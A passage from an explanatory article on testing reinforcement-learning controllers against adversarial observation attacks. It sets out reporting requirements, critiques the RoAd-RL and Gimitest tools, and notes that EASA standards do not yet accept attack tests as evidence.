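- the attacker's knowledge, including whether it can use the network's weights, the simulator and any defence placed in front of the policy
- the distribution of starts, the number of episodes, the random seeds and the definition of a failure
- every attack tried, including those that did little damage, and the results of the checks for gradient masking
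- the median and the worst policy from several training runs

A claim about a training method needs results from several training runs, because it covers every policy the method might produce and test episodes measure only one finished policy. The best of ten runs may be lucky. The median indicates what a developer should expect, and the worst gives a sense of what could go wrong, although five runs have only a 41% chance of including at least one from the worst tenth of all possible runs.

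Reports should also say how testers tuned the attacks for each policy. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the settings that produce the strongest learned adversary against one policy often work badly against another. A policy may therefore look robust only because testers tuned the adversary on a different policy. To avoid this, they used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, compared with the 30 to 200 they say earlier work typically used.

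Measuring the winning attacker on new episodes is even more important with this many attackers, because the lowest of 2,328 averages could be about 3.5 standard errors too low by chance.

### RoAd-RL and Gimitest

Software can make these tests easier to repeat, but it can also set a low standard if testers run only the built-in attacks. The built-in attacks in RoAd-RL all use gradients. The library has no learned adversary, and Mohan and colleagues leave black-box attacks and certificates to future work. The library does report measures beyond the average return, including the average over the worst episodes and the share of episodes that end early.

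RoAd-RL's tests of defences have a more serious weakness, in that the attack cannot adapt to the defence. The attack changes the observation before the defence processes it, and the library gives the attack the policy but not the defence. One defence averages the last three observations and raised a SAC policy's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. An attacker who knew about the averaging could repeat the same perturbation for three steps, and the averaging would leave it unchanged. The score of 0.752 may therefore overstate the benefit.

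In the benchmark, a PPO policy for motorway driving scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence, perhaps because it takes the same action whatever it observes. The benchmark lists one trained policy for each algorithm and task, so its three random seeds seem to vary only the test episodes.

Gimitest, by Gross and colleagues, is a framework in which users write their own tests. They can change the environment before or after every step and access the network's internals, so they could add PGD or a learned adversary. The only observation attack Gross and colleagues demonstrate is FGSM on Mountain Car, and they report where the action changed but not how much the return fell.

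Gimitest is more useful for finding failures that occur without false observations. On LunarLander, Gross and colleagues varied the initial force on the spacecraft and compared random testing with two guided searches, which found failures in different regions. On a pole-balancing task, they found more than 100 cases in which a policy succeeded from one starting position but failed from an easier one, with the pole closer to upright.

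RoAd-RL suits quick comparisons under standard gradient attacks, and Gimitest suits custom tests and searches over starting conditions. A tester would still have to add learned adversaries to support the claim about a suite of attacks fitted to the policy. Andam and colleagues provide some in their library, advrl.

### Do official standards accept attack tests?

As of late 2026, no official standard seems to accept surviving an attack as sufficient evidence for a learned controller. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is still developing its rules for machine learning and plans to base them on its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The tasks it has set include a framework for trustworthy AI, acceptable ways to show compliance, and changes to the rules for particular areas of aviation. None of these tasks specifies an attack test that a controller could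 pass to show compliance. A developer who offers a PGD result as evidence would therefore have to justify the choice of attack, budget and test conditions for that controller.
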